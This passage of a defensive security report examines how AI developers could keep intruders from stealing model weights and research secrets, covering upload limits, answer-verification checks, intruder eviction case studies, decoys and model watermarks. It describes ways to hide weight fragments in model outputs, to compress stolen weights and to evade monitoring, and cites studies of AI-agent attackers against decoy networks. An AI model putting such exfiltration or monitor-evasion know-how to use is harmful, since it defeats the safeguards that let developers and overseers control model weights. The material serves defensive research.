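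Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had put "preliminary" controls on outgoing traffic around the systems that hold its model weights. Its security systems can block unusually heavy outgoing traffic. The controls are among more than 100 security measures, including a requirement that two people authorise access to weights. Anthropic aimed these measures mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. It expected to lower the traffic limits over time until even a thief who had compromised much of its network would find it very difficult to take a model before being detected. The announcement gives no figure for the limits.

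This is difficult because customers' answers have to leave through the same boundary. *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a 2024 Redwood Research blog post by a writer who is not a security expert, guessed that there was a 25% chance that limits could cheaply force a thief to break into the building, and a 60% chance that they would at least be a useful line of defence. This cautious hope rested partly on an estimate that a developer's best model might generate about as many tokens over its lifetime as it has parameters.

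That estimate looks much too low for a popular model. By Sarbakysh and Moskvin's figures, 72 chips could generate 1.05 trillion tokens in about 17 days. Those figures are for DeepSeek-R1, which is smaller than the example model and so probably faster to run, but a large developer has far more than 72 chips.

Redwood also proposed compressing the answers. The strong model would sit behind the limit, with copies of a weaker model on both sides. Because the weaker model can predict most of an answer, the strong model's servers would need to send only the information that the weaker model could not have predicted. In the optimistic case, each token would take a tenth of a bit. The 72 chips would then send 9 kilobytes a second instead of 1.4 megabytes, but eight such groups would still send more than the 67 kilobytes a second that an intruder needs. (An intruder could not use all of that traffic,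 since customers would notice if their answers turned into nonsense.)

Rinberg, Carrell and their co-authors tested how far such compression can go. By adapting the weaker model to the topic of the conversation, they compressed text to about 9% of its original size without losing anything. That is still more than one bit per token, over ten times Redwood's optimistic figure. When they asked the strong model to rewrite its answer more briefly, they got the size down to about 3%.

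In their most extreme method, a small model drafts an answer and asks a large model ten yes-or-no questions about it, so the large model sends only ten bits across the boundary and no text. On easier tests, the small model then corrected 23% to 72% of the answers that it had got wrong and the large model had got right. On harder ones, it corrected 7% to 38%. These results overstate how well the method works, because the large model could see the correct answers when it replied. On most of the easier tests, the small model did nearly as well when it answered its own questions, so much of the improvement came from checking its work.

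Egress limits suit an unreleased model better than a popular one, because a few hundred researchers need far less output than millions of customers. Redwood suggested giving the researchers workstations inside the protected area so that most of the output never has to leave. An unreleased model is also the one a rival would most like to copy.

Speech, images and video make it harder to set limits on outgoing data. Brown and colleagues estimate that a customer who listens to half an hour of generated speech a day receives about a thousand times as much data as one who reads ten pages of text. They suggest keeping the language model on separate servers from those that send out the finished speech or pictures, so that the servers with the weights need to send only text.

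The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) goes further, aiming to withstand attacks by the most capable states by 2028 or 2029. It would keep weights in enclosed systems whose connections physically cannot carry more than a set amount of data. Anything larger would have to leave on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that a developer training one model across several data centres might find this unworkable. It would also make the people who handle the drives more attractive to a rival, since network limits don't apply to a drive carried out by hand. Encryption would still protect the contents as long as the key stayed safe.

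### Compressed weights

The time a theft takes also depends on how small the thief can make the file. Companies already compress models, usually by a factor of two to four, to run them more cheaply. Brown and colleagues argue that a thief can compress a model much further, because the stolen copy does not have to work until the thief has repaired the damage with some additional training. They claim compression of 16 to 100 times with little loss, enough to shorten a theft from months to days.

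The evidence is strongest for a very small model, with 1.5 billion parameters, which was compressed from the usual 16 bits per parameter to a little over one. After repair, it scored 54.9% on a test of general knowledge, compared with 56.5% for the original. The repair used about 0.01% as much text as the original training.

A model with 7 billion parameters did worse. Its score fell from 70.5% to 48.5% at the strongest compression tested, on a test where guessing scores about 25%. At the mildest compression it scored 65.5%, no better than an existing method. The comparison between the two models is not quite fair, because the larger one got only a twentieth as much repair training.

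The claim of 100-fold compression is based on a model with 70 billion parameters. Brown and colleagues found that the model's weights stayed close to the originals under extreme compression, but they did not test how well the compressed model answered questions. They suggest that larger models are easier to compress, which would be bad for developers. However, these tests don't show whether a leading model would keep its abilities in programming or long tasks.

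If the smaller claim holds for leading models, egress limits become much less effective. Sixteenfold compression would leave one bit per parameter and shrink the example file from 1.05 terabytes to about 130 gigabytes. At 0.1 megabytes a second, the copy would take 15 days instead of 122. Even if the repair took an extra month, the rival would have the model in service after two and a half months instead of five. The developer would have to cut its limit to an eighth to restore the original delay. With hundredfold compression, the copy would take less than two and a half days.

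Brown and colleagues tried to make weights harder to compress, but their method increased the size of the compressed file by only 3% to 10%. They had more success with a hidden mark that records when and where a particular copy of the weights was in use. The mark takes almost no resources to add and survived ordinary further training, though they did not test it against deliberate attempts to remove it. It could help a developer work out what kind of theft it has suffered, though it cannot prevent one. If investigators found two stolen copies with dates three months apart, they could conclude that the thief probably had lasting access.

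### Checking the model's answers

An intruder who controls the servers that run a model could try to hide pieces of the weights in its answers to customers. Filters that look for odd text can catch clumsy attempts, but Rinberg, Karvonen and their co-authors think a capable attacker could get past such filters. They propose checking whether the model would really have given each answer.

Language models choose each token partly at random, but the computer generates this randomness from a starting number, the seed. The same model with the same prompt and seed should give almost the same answer every time. The check works as follows:

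1. The developer logs every prompt, answer and seed.
2. A separate server with a trusted copy of the model reruns a random sample of them.
3. It scores how plausible each token is, given the seed, and flags those that the model would have been very unlikely to choose.

Because computers round numbers slightly differently, even untampered answers do not always match exactly. In the tests, about 2% of tokens had more than one plausible choice. To avoid the alarm, an attacker can hide information only in those choices. The check also takes less computing time than producing the answer, because the server can examine all the tokens at once instead of generating them one by one.

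The team tested the method on 500 prompts with four public models of 3 billion to 30 billion parameters. For the largest model, they calculated that an attacker who stayed below the alarm threshold could use less than 0.5% of the traffic to carry stolen data. If a developer sends out a terabyte a day, stealing a one-terabyte model this way would take more than 200 days instead of one. This is a worst-case bound, and the team expects real leaks to be slower.

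The paper gives different false alarm rates in its abstract (below 1%) and its main text (0.01%). At 1%, a security team would have to investigate one in every hundred tokens, which would be impossible for a busy service. The tests also left out speculative decoding, a common way of speeding up answers.

Compression weakens this defence too. If the one-terabyte model uses one byte per parameter, compressing it to a sixteenth of its size at two bytes per parameter would cut the 200 days to about 25, which is fast enough to keep up with new releases. The security team would still have more than three weeks to notice the intruder by other means.

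The method works only if the attacker cannot tamper with the logs or the checking server, predict which answers the server will check, or send data out by any other route. An intruder who has been in the network for a year has had time to undermine some of these conditions, so the checking server needs to be well separated from everything else.

Checking the model's answers for leaked data is also less effective against a thief who wants to act quickly. It forces an attacker to either leak the file slowly or be detected, and someone who wants only one copy may not mind being detected once the whole file is out. The developer can prevent this by holding back answers until they pass the check, but customers then have to wait longer.

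### Keeping weights encrypted

A computer that uses confidential computing keeps data, such as model weights, encrypted in memory. It decrypts the data only for a calculation, inside an isolated area that even its own operating system cannot read, according to RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*. A hacker who takes over the rest of the machine can copy only an encrypted file, which is useless without the key.

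Current chips do not do this well enough to stop the most capable states. Thiergart and colleagues point out that Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the main processor for part of their protection, and that commercial products do not claim to resist physical attacks. They also do not prevent someone from combining several permitted operations to extract data. New hardware features take years to develop, so a developer that wants better protection has to press chipmakers for it well in advance.

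### Weights or secrets

These defences do little to protect secrets. Under a limit of 0.1 megabytes a second, an intruder could send out Dean's kilobyte in a hundredth of a second. As developers make weights harder to move, secrets become the easier target for an intruder who already has access to both.

A patient intruder also has to consider the access they would lose if a transfer were detected. If the daily chance of detection is nearly 0.6%, an intruder who only reads documents can expect to stay for about another 176 days. If copying a model adds a 30% risk of discovery (a made-up figure), each copy shortens that expected stay by an average of 53 days. That risk would be worth taking for a major new model, but probably not for every small update. An intruder might therefore collect secrets every week but copy weights only once a year.

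Whether the model files are worth the larger risk of being noticed depends on what the rival can use. A military hacking unit that wants a working model now, or a rival with few good researchers, has reason to take that risk. A rival with strong researchers and enough chips would get more from the developer's research secrets.

An intruder who expects to lose access soon has little future access left to protect and may take the weights at the last moment. This could be an employee who is about to resign or a hacker who suspects that the security team is close. A developer that detects a large outgoing transfer should not assume that the theft began that day.

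## Why entrenched intruders are hard to remove

Intruders can keep their access even after they are detected. Nortel was still losing emails five years after it discovered a break-in. To remove an established intruder, a company has to close every way back in at about the same time, and some of those ways look like ordinary staff accounts.

### SolarWinds and the forged passes

Some of the most detailed public instructions for removing a state intruder are in *Eviction Guidance for Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise*. CISA, the American government's cybersecurity agency, wrote them after Russian hackers broke into government agencies and companies in 2020 through Orion, software from the American firm SolarWinds that monitors large computer networks. The hackers hid their code in Orion updates released between March and June, according to HealthITSecurity's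 *DHS CISA Shares Remediation, Risk Guidance for SolarWinds Compromise*. Customers installed the updates because they trusted SolarWinds, and the campaign became public only in December.

In some networks, the hackers then attacked the system that verifies users' identities. In many companies, an employee logs in once to a central server, which issues a signed electronic pass that other services, such as Microsoft's cloud, accept instead of a password. The server signs every pass with the same secret key, so an intruder who steals the key can make passes for any employee, including administrators. CISA notes that the hackers also got around the requirement for a second proof of identity. A cloud service doesn't need to ask for this proof when the pass indicates that the user has already given it.

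Deleting the malicious code from Orion closed the hackers' original entrance but did not stop them from logging in. Changing every employee's password would not have stopped them either, because the forged passes did not depend on passwords. A victim company had to replace the signing key. Even that might not have been enough, since CISA also found hackers using compromised applications inside a victim's Microsoft cloud account, and applications can have their own credentials.

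### The steps of an eviction

To remove an intruder, the company first has to find every foothold. It maps the trust relationships between its systems and works out which passwords the intruder could have obtained. A password stored on one server may open a second machine that holds more passwords, so investigators have to follow the whole chain. If they cannot confirm that all activity on the exposed accounts was legitimate, CISA advises them to assume that the intruder had the most powerful credentials on the affected server. They often cannot confirm this because the logs from the first months of the intrusion have expired.

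Missing a single foothold can undo the rest of the work. Suppose that an intruder has ten ways back in and investigators have a 95% chance of finding each. Their chance of finding all ten is about 60%, and with 20 it falls to 36%. (Investigators who recognise one hidden account will probably recognise others like it, so the true chances may be better.)

During the search, the company has to avoid alerting the intruder. NSA and its partner agencies advise organisations to understand an intruder's access fully before they respond in any way the intruder could see. An intruder who notices a blocked account can switch to a backdoor that nobody has found, or install a new one. Secrecy is difficult when the investigators' own email may be compromised, so they need separate computers and accounts. Meanwhile the theft continues. (Some defenders leave an intruder in place on purpose, to watch it.)

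The next step is to cut off all of the intruder's access at once. CISA's guidance starts with disconnecting the whole network from the internet, so that the intruder can't react to the defenders' next steps. CISA warned senior managers that the disconnection would last several days, and SoS-VO's *CISA*, a summary of the guidance, puts it at three to five. A company may overlook a link to a supplier or a branch office, or its managers may want to reconnect before the technical staff have finished.

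Staff have to replace more than users' passwords to lock an intruder out. Networks that run on Microsoft's Active Directory have an account called krbtgt, whose key protects the tickets that let users move between services. Active Directory keeps the previous key as well as the current one, so a forged ticket can still work after one reset. Staff therefore have to reset the key twice, waiting for the first reset to reach every server before starting the second. They also remove any device registered for two-factor authentication that nobody can account for.

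CISA schedules most of the password changes after the company has rebuilt the affected machines. Otherwise, an intruder's software on an uncleaned machine could capture the new passwords. Passwords used by programs rather than people are easy to miss, because staff may not know where all of them are. Staff may also avoid changing one because an important system could stop working.

Staff rebuild a machine by wiping it and reinstalling its software. CISA calls for this wherever the intruder altered a machine, but says it may be unnecessary where the intruder only read data. If the investigation misses an alteration, staff may therefore leave a compromised machine in use. Rebuilding also fails if the reinstalled software contains malicious code. For example, reinstalling one of the compromised Orion versions from SolarWinds' official release would have brought the malicious code back.

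After reconnecting, the company watches for the intruder's return. CISA allows 60 days for tightening control of administrators' accounts, and says that comparing activity with administrators' normal behavior is often the only way to spot something wrong. Alder quotes CISA's warning that the SolarWinds hackers had "demonstrated extreme patience with follow-on activity". F5's intruders reportedly did almost nothing for more than a year, so 60 days without visible activity are weak evidence that an eviction worked.

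### Volt Typhoon and the victims' own tools

If the intruder has installed nothing, investigators have no malicious program to find. Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group, mostly uses valid accounts and the administrative tools already on its victims' machines. American agencies saw signs that it had kept access to some victims' networks for at least five years (CISA, 2024). To remove such a group, investigators have to decide whether each suspicious command, possibly typed years earlier, came from an administrator or the intruder.

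Jen Easterly, then CISA's director, said that the agency's teams had removed Volt Typhoon from organisations in several sectors and that what they had found was "likely the tip of the iceberg" (quoted in TSA, 2024).

In December 2023 the FBI also disrupted the KV botnet, a network of hacked routers that the group used to disguise its traffic. Brett Leatherman, a senior FBI cyber official, said in May 2025 that the group had since hacked more devices but had "not fully reconstituted" (Nextgov/FCW, *FBI awaits signal that Salt Typhoon is fully excised from telecom firms*, 2025).

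However, Volt Typhoon had started building a replacement network before the FBI acted. Researchers at the telecommunications company Lumen call it Silent Train, according to Help Net Security's *Volt Typhoon targeted enterprise control planes via ever-changing "Silent Train" relay network* (2026). Some of the decline Leatherman described may therefore have been a move to this less visible network.

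Volt Typhoon's Silent Train network makes it harder to detect the hackers if they return. *A breakthrough for the group on the trail of Chinese hackers* (McLaughlin, 2026) reports that they connect through a new chain of up to six virtual networks and hacked devices for each session. *Black Lotus Labs details Volt Typhoon's Silent Train network* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) says they can build a new chain in less than two minutes and that sessions average about four hours. A victim that blocks the internet addresses from the last break-in will therefore probably not block the next one.

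The group also used previously unknown flaws to break into systems that manage many other machines. From there it could control those machines without breaking into each one, and it left few traces. In several cases it erased or altered logs. Another group, whose infrastructure overlaps with Silent Train, stole encryption keys from Cisco's network controllers. AI developers have similar central systems, such as the software that assigns work to thousands of chips. An intruder who controlled that software might reach the weights without leaving much evidence on the machines that hold them.

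Volt Typhoon's five years of access is a poor estimate of how long a thief could keep copying models. American officials believe the group wants to be able to disrupt essential services during a conflict, so it can stay almost inactive until then. By contrast, a rival that wants each new model has to keep moving large files. Volt Typhoon's record is more relevant to an intruder who reads a few research documents at a time.

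### Salt Typhoon and the telecom companies

Salt Typhoon, another Chinese group, broke into at least nine large American telecom and broadband companies. It collected records of who had called whom and, in fewer cases, listened to calls and read text messages. American officials began investigating in late spring 2024. That December, officials said the hackers were still in the networks and there was no timeline for removing them, according to Axios' *Telcos struggle to boot Chinese hackers from networks* (2024). Anne Neuberger, a White House security official, said none of the companies had fully removed the hackers, according to APH Networks' *AT&T, Verizon No Longer Detecting 'Salt Typhoon' Activity on Their Networks*.

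By the end of that month, two companies had reported better news. AT&T said it detected no activity by state hackers in its networks, according to Fortune's *AT&T says its network is now clear after Salt Typhoon hack* (2024). Verizon said it had contained the incident and that an independent security firm had confirmed this, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Both statements could have been true while the hackers still had a way in, because an inactive intruder may go undetected and containing an intruder only means stopping it from spreading.

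In his May 2025 interview, Leatherman described the hackers as largely contained but said the FBI had no signal that they were completely gone from some of the networks. The companies were still checking whether the hackers had created extra ways in. CyberScoop's *Top FBI cyber official* reports that Leatherman later, as head of the FBI's cyber division, called them "dormant" and "locked into the location they're in". By the FBI's account, some access probably survived for about a year after the investigation began.

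Officials continued to disagree about whether the Salt Typhoon hackers were still inside government networks. In December 2025 Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said, "I believe they're still inside", but acknowledged that some government agencies thought otherwise, according to Washington Examiner's *Mark Warner concerned remnants of Chinese Salt Typhoon hack ‘still inside’ government* (2025). That month investigators also discovered a break-in affecting the email of congressional committee staff. They believed the same group was responsible, according to ITPro's *Salt Typhoon attack on US congressional email system*.

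Senator Maria Cantwell asked AT&T and Verizon for evidence for their claims. She said the companies referred her to security reviews by Mandiant but refused to hand them over and prevented Mandiant from doing so, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cantwell Says AT&T, Verizon Blocked Salt Typhoon Inquiry* (2026). The companies may have had something to hide, or may have worried that the reviews would help other hackers, but either way outsiders could not check their claims.

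The question was still open in late 2026. An FBI official said in February that the threat from the group was "still very, very much ongoing", according to CyberScoop's *FBI* (2026). Starks (2026) notes in *Bipartisan Senate leaders introduce bill to bolster telecom cybersecurity* that federal officials have repeated the warning since. These warnings are about a group that has affected more than 80 countries, so they are not evidence that it is still inside AT&T or Verizon. In September, Warner and the Republican senator Ted Cruz introduced the bill Starks describes, which would let telecom companies choose to have outside assessors certify their security.

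Several features of telecom networks made the hackers hard to remove. According to the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), the hackers often altered routers to keep long-term access and used trusted connections between providers. Warner said that removing them would require replacing thousands of outdated routers and switches. *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026) describes a 2022 report for CISA that had already found "major structural vulnerabilities" in American networks. A phone company also cannot disconnect its network for five days while it removes intruders.

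T-Mobile seems to have had an easier time because it found the hackers early. SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026) reports that, after months of looking for suspicious activity, the company's security chief and three colleagues went to a data centre in Bellevue, Washington, and cut the cable of a compromised system. The case fits Leatherman's explanation that removal is usually harder because the longer hackers have a foothold, the more ways they can create to keep it.

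### Midnight Blizzard at Microsoft

An AI developer has more in common with Microsoft than with a phone company. In late November 2023, the Russian group that Microsoft calls Midnight Blizzard, which was also behind the SolarWinds campaign, got into an old test account by guessing its password. From there it reached a small percentage of Microsoft's corporate email accounts, including those of senior leaders and security staff. Microsoft said the hackers were at first looking for what the company knew about them. This is why investigators should not use ordinary email to discuss plans for removing intruders.

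Microsoft detected the attack on 12 January 2024 and started its response immediately. By March the hackers were using information from the stolen emails to break into other systems, or try to, and had reached some of the company's source code, according to Microsoft (2024). ITPro's *Microsoft says Midnight Blizzard hacker group accessed source code and internal systems* reports that the emails contained "secrets of different types", some of which customers had exchanged with Microsoft. Some kinds of attack also increased, with as much as ten times more password guessing in February than in January, according to the company's statement in Kowatek's *Microsoft says Kremlin-backed hackers accessed its source and internal systems*.

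Microsoft could not delete the stolen emails, because the copies were on the hackers' computers. It could only find every password and key in them and replace each one before the hackers tried it. A one-off theft of documents can therefore lead to persistent access. An AI developer that has lost internal messages or code should assume that the thief is searching them for credentials, even if nobody can find an intruder in the network.

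Microsoft's experience also suggests that skill and money do not guarantee a quick eviction. Microsoft is one of the world's largest security companies, yet it was still dealing with these hackers about two months after detecting them.

### What would be different at an AI developer

Evicting intruders would be easier in some ways for an AI developer than for a telecom company. An AI developer's equipment is newer, and it can wipe and reinstall large numbers of similar servers automatically. It can also stop work without cutting off emergency calls. Disconnecting a data centre from the internet need not ruin a training run, and if staff have to restart the machines, the run can continue from its last checkpoint. However, customers would lose access to any models in the disconnected part of the network.

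Eviction is also harder at an AI developer because researchers constantly write new code, start new experiments and give programs access to data. Investigators' lists of accounts and machines may be out of date by the time they are finished. CISA wants defenders to compare new activity with normal behaviour, which is harder to define when so much changes. Many developers also rent computers from cloud providers, so they cannot inspect or rebuild everything themselves. The second break-in at Fireworks AI came through such a provider.

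A developer may also hesitate to stop work because it would lose some of its lead. The simple model of the lag suggests that this loss is usually worth accepting. In the main example, a successful eviction raises the rival's average lag over the next year from 1.75 months to four, a gain of 2.25 months for the developer. Stopping all work for five days loses at most a sixth of a month of lead, so it is worthwhile even if the eviction has only a 7% chance of success. A halt of a full month would need a 44% chance. These figures leave out lost sales and any ground lost to competitors that stole nothing.

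A long investigation can do the developer more harm than a short halt. Suppose the developer can either act now or investigate quietly for three months and then be certain of removing the intruder. If it waits, the rival gets another copy, and the rival's lag over the year averages about 2.9 months instead of the four it would average after an immediate success. If a failed attempt would leave the intruder copying for the rest of the year, acting now is better unless it would fail more than half the time. The agencies' advice to wait makes most sense when investigators know little about the intruder's access, since a hasty attempt would then probably fail.

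### Clearing the weight stores or the whole company

If a developer can protect the model weights separately, it can secure them at once and still investigate the rest of its network quietly. The weights are in far fewer places than the developer's documents, and few employees need direct access to them. The developer could set up a new storage system on new machines, with new keys and a short list of users, and move the weights there before it finishes searching the rest of the company. The intruders could still steal research secrets during the investigation, but no more models.

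Moving the model to a new store works only if the developer knows where all the copies are. Besides the main store, there may be checkpoints on the training machines, copies on the servers that answer customers, and versions that researchers have saved for tests. The new store must also be independent of the old login system. If administrators enter it with the company's ordinary electronic passes, an intruder with a stolen signing key can enter it too. The move may also alert an intruder, who could try to take the latest model before losing the chance.

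Removing intruders from the whole company is hard because research secrets are in email, chat, shared documents and code on almost every employee's laptop. An intruder needs only one working account to keep reading some of them. Replacing passwords and rebuilding machines also won't remove an employee who works for a rival, since the company will give that person a new password too.

If a developer removes intruders only from the systems that store its model weights, they can no longer steal models but can still steal research secrets, which can be valuable. In the earlier example, if a rival could keep reading the developer's research and this raised its pace from 50% to 80% of the developer's, the benefit of its last stolen copy would run out after two and a half years instead of one. Reading the research would speed up a rival with weak researchers or few chips much less, so securing the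 weights would remove most of the danger.

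## Watching and misleading an intruder once it is found

A developer that finds an intruder can delay evicting it, either to watch and learn how far it has got or to let it steal false material. Either choice allows some real theft to continue, so the developer has to decide how long to tolerate that.

### The price of another week

Let q be the chance that an eviction attempted today removes the intruder completely, and V the value of a complete eviction. If the developer waits a week, V falls by c, because the intruder keeps stealing. Meanwhile the chance of success rises by Δq as investigators learn more, and any false material the intruder takes sets the rival back by s. Waiting is worthwhile if:

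(q + Δq) × (V − c) + s > q × V

All the values can be measured in months of the rival's average lag over the next year. In the main example of the lag model, V is 2.25 months, and each further copy of the model shortens that lag by 1.1 months, or about 0.09 months for each week of waiting. If q is 60%, a week of watching is worthwhile once it raises q above about 62%, even if the intruder takes no false material. A small improvement in the search is enough to do this. In the earlier example of an intruder with ten ways back in, raising the chance of finding each one from 95% to 96% raises the overall chance of success from 60% to 66%.

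Most of the loss comes when the intruder copies a model. If the developer acts just before the next copy, the rival's average lag over the following year rises from 1.75 months to 4.9. If it acts just after, the lag rises to only 3.6 months. Guaranteed success after the copy is therefore worth about as much as a 60% chance of success before it. Watching makes much more sense once the intruder can no longer reach the weights and only research secrets are at risk.

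The developer should preserve evidence while it watches the intruder. The cybersecurity agencies of five countries advise victims to collect logs and other data before taking any action against an intruder (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2020).

The developer can also reduce the risk of watching an intruder by moving them somewhere harmless. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a defence for web applications in which a router sends every later request from a confirmed attacker to an isolated copy of the application, so even a working attack affects only the copy. A research network is harder to imitate, because an intruder who has read the engineers' email for months would notice if the messages stopped or became repetitive.

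### Doctored technology for Soviet spies

The best-known case of feeding a thief false material comes from the Cold War. In 1970 the Soviet Union set up Directorate T, a KGB unit that collected Western science and technology through an operating arm called Line X. Vladimir Vetrov, an engineer who evaluated the stolen material, later began passing the unit's papers to French intelligence, which gave him the code name Farewell. *The Farewell Dossier*, by Gus Weiss, describes how the Americans used those papers to feed the Soviets false material. Weiss, who worked for the National Security Council, the president's foreign policy staff, came up with the idea.

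Vetrov supplied 4,000 documents. They named more than 200 Line X officers and contained over 100 leads on people those officers had recruited. They also showed that Line X had obtained between two-thirds and three-quarters of what Moscow had asked for, and listed what it was still looking for.

France told the United States about Vetrov in July 1981. In January 1982 Weiss proposed to CIA director William Casey that the United States supply the items on the list in versions that would look genuine on arrival and fail later, rather than try to have the officers expelled immediately. He thought the plan would "succeed even if compromised", because the KGB would probably reject everything Line X collected if it found out.

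According to Weiss, altered computer chips ended up in Soviet military equipment, flawed turbines were installed on a gas pipeline, and defective plans disrupted chemical plants and a tractor factory. The Pentagon added misleading information about stealth aircraft and space defence. After this deception, Casey sent his deputy to warn NATO governments about Line X. They expelled or exposed about 200 Soviet intelligence officers and their sources, and Line X collapsed in Europe.

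Weiss had an interest in presenting his own plan as a success. He does not estimate the damage, or how much genuine technology Line X collected while the operation ran. He also writes that the Soviet space shuttle was a design NASA had rejected. This is hard to reconcile with its close resemblance to the American shuttle and the uncrewed flight it completed in 1988.

The list of missing items made the operation possible because the CIA could see from it what the Soviets would accept without much persuasion. An AI developer has no informant like Vetrov, but it can learn something similar by watching what the intruder searches for.

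### The disputed pipeline explosion

Thomas Reed, a former Air Force secretary who served with Weiss on the National Security Council, made a more dramatic claim in a 2004 memoir. According to The Moscow Times' *CIA Sabotage 'Helped Crush Soviet Economy'*, he wrote that the CIA had slipped the Soviets faulty software for controlling a Siberian gas pipeline. By his account, the software raised the pressure beyond what the joints could bear and caused an enormous explosion in the summer of 1982, which American satellites detected. Reed said the CIA had approved publication of these details.

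Vasily Pchelintsev, who ran the KGB's office in the Tyumen region at the time, called the story "rubbish" in The Moscow Times' *KGB Veteran Denies CIA Caused '82 Blast*. He said the region had only one gas explosion that year, in April, near Tobolsk. A government commission blamed the builders for not weighting the pipe down in marshy ground or giving it a bend to allow for changes in temperature. The pipe was not part of the export line to Western Europe, and workers repaired the damage in a day.

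Neither man was a neutral witness. Reed had a book to sell, and if Pchelintsev had confirmed the story, he would have been admitting that sabotage had succeeded in his own region. The National Security Archive's *Agent Farewell and the Siberian Pipeline Explosion* (2013) retells Reed's story but dates the explosion to around Halloween, and says the archive had found no primary documents. Weiss mentions the flawed turbines but neither the software nor an explosion, though he may have had to leave secrets out. The story is poor evidence of what doctored technology can do, because it has one main witness and no agreed date.

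### Flawed blueprints for Iran

Doctored material may help the thief, because it must contain enough truth to be convincing. In early 2000, a Russian nuclear engineer working for the CIA, nicknamed Merlin, took blueprints for a firing set, a nuclear weapon component, to Vienna. The blueprints contained dozens of hidden errors, and the CIA hoped that Iran would spend years trying to build a device that could never work, according to AP's *CIA asset 'Merlin' testifies about mission at CIA leak trial*. Nobody answered the door at Iran's mission, so he left the blueprints in a mailbox. The Iranians never contacted him, but he testified that he and senior CIA officials considered the operation a success.

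James Risen, a *New York Times* reporter, gave a different account in a 2006 book. He wrote that the Russian had alerted the Iranians to the flaws, and that they may have ignored the errors and extracted useful information from the blueprints, according to The Irish Times' *US agency accused of Iran gaffes on nuclear weapons*. The CIA said every chapter of the book contained serious inaccuracies, and Merlin testified that parts of it were completely untrue. The Columbian's *Imprisoned ex-CIA officer loses appeal of leak conviction* reports that Risen relied on anonymous sources when he suggested the operation had helped Iran. None of these accounts shows that Iran used the blueprints for anything.

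There is better evidence that an expert could see something was wrong. *'Operation Merlin'*, an opinion column by Gareth Porter in Middle East Eye, draws on evidence from the trial of a CIA officer accused of leaking the story to Risen. When Merlin first saw the plans, he told his handlers the plans were fake and important parts were missing. The parts list was also in English, although the plans were supposed to come from former Soviet engineers. The handlers told him the gaps were deliberate, but in Porter's account they had not known about the gaps until Merlin pointed them out.

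The Iranians had reason to be suspicious of Merlin's blueprints, which came unrequested from a stranger. An intruder in an AI developer's network has less reason, because it chooses what to take, much as Line X received things it had gone looking for. The intruder may still have experts as good as Merlin to examine what it brings back.

### Decoys that raise an alarm

A developer can plant decoys in its network before it has found an intruder. A decoy is a machine, file or password that nobody has a legitimate reason to use, so any use of it suggests an intruder. The developer could create a file that looks like its newest checkpoint, or an internal document containing a password that opens nothing and alerts the security team when someone tries it.

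Decoy passwords can expose a thief who has already left the network. If Microsoft had planted one in the emails that Russian hackers stole, it would have raised an alarm when the hackers tried it.

Ferguson-Walter (2022), in *Imposing a Cyber Penalty Against Attackers with Cyber Deception*, summarises several controlled experiments on how well decoys work. She is an American government researcher who worked on them. The first followed a team of three professional testers, people who attack networks in order to find weaknesses, through four exercises about six months apart:

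1. The testers did not know about the decoys, which made up 19% of the machines on their part of the network but attracted 83% of their attacks.
2. They knew that there were decoys but still could not identify or avoid them.
3. The researchers told them that there were decoys when there were none. They spent a lot of time looking for them and confidently labelled some real machines as fake.
4. They received the decoy system's user guide in advance. This time they avoided setting off alarms, but had to use slower, older methods.

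Three people are too few to establish much, and they may have learned from one exercise to the next. The larger Tularosa study therefore used more than 130 security professionals with an average of eight years' experience. Each worked alone on a network of 50 real machines. Some also faced 50 decoys, and some were warned of possible deception.

Everyone who faced decoys set off an alarm before breaking into a real machine. Half of the machines were decoys, and they attracted 52% of commands, about what random choice would produce. The decoys may therefore have worked more because there were many of them than because they were appealing. Successful uses of the most popular attack fell by 65%.

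The warning made the decoys more effective. Warned participants targeted twice as many decoys as unwarned ones. Only 25% of the warned participants tried to use stolen passwords, compared with 53% of people who faced no decoys and received no warning.

These results probably exaggerate the effect on a state intruder. The participants had at most two days, and nobody was defending the network, so they had little reason to be careful. An intruder with months could use the slow methods of the fourth exercise. An insider who opens only the files needed for the job might never touch a decoy. A curious colleague or a backup program could also set off false alarms.

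Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has been testing such tools with 121 organisations. It warns that badly configured decoys can miss intruders and give defenders a false sense of security, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Plugs Gap in Cyber-Deception Guidance*. About 90% of the organisations preferred not to advertise their decoys, which may be a mistake given the Tularosa results.

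Decoys may also work on AI systems that attack autonomously. In *Perry* (2025), an attacker based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet stole data in two of ten runs on a network without decoys and in none of 30 runs with them. It sent about 90% of its commands to the decoys. Two successes are too few to measure the effect well, and much more capable models have appeared since. More recent research cited in *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* found that AI agents kept acting on traps they said they had recognised. However, *Optional Traps* (2026) cautions that few studies of AI attackers compare a network with decoys to an equally well-secured network without them. Some of the apparent benefit may therefore come from other fixes made at the same time.

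### Marking a model

A developer can also train a model to respond in an unusual way to a secret phrase. If a rival later releases or sells access to a suspiciously similar model, the developer can enter the phrase and check for that response, as Banerjee suggests.

The marker must survive any further training by the thief and still be hard to find. *KinGuard* (2026) argues that these aims conflict, because a marker survives changes only if the model has deeply memorised a phrase and its response, which makes the marker harder to hide. It instead proposes teaching the model a set of relationships and later testing whether a suspect model understands them, without expecting a fixed answer.

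A developer can mark its model without doing much harm to its own users. *ForgetMark* (2026) marks a model by making it unlearn selected material, then tests suspected copies with a secret set of questions. It reports that the method identified every marked model, that the models kept their normal performance, and that the marker survived moderate further training. *iSeal* (2025) adds a secret key, partly to stop anyone from claiming another developer's model by guessing.

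Memorised markers are harder to rely on against a determined thief. *EverTracer* (2025) notes that researchers had not yet systematically studied attacks designed to erase such markers. Its own method requires the probability that the suspect model assigns to each token, which a rival can refuse to reveal.

A marker works even against a thief who never returns, because it is already in the stolen copy. A different marker in each checkpoint would also help to date the theft, like the hidden mark described earlier. But the developer has to be able to query the suspect model, which it can't do if a state uses the stolen weights only inside its own agencies. The marker also does nothing to slow that state down.

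### Altered checkpoints

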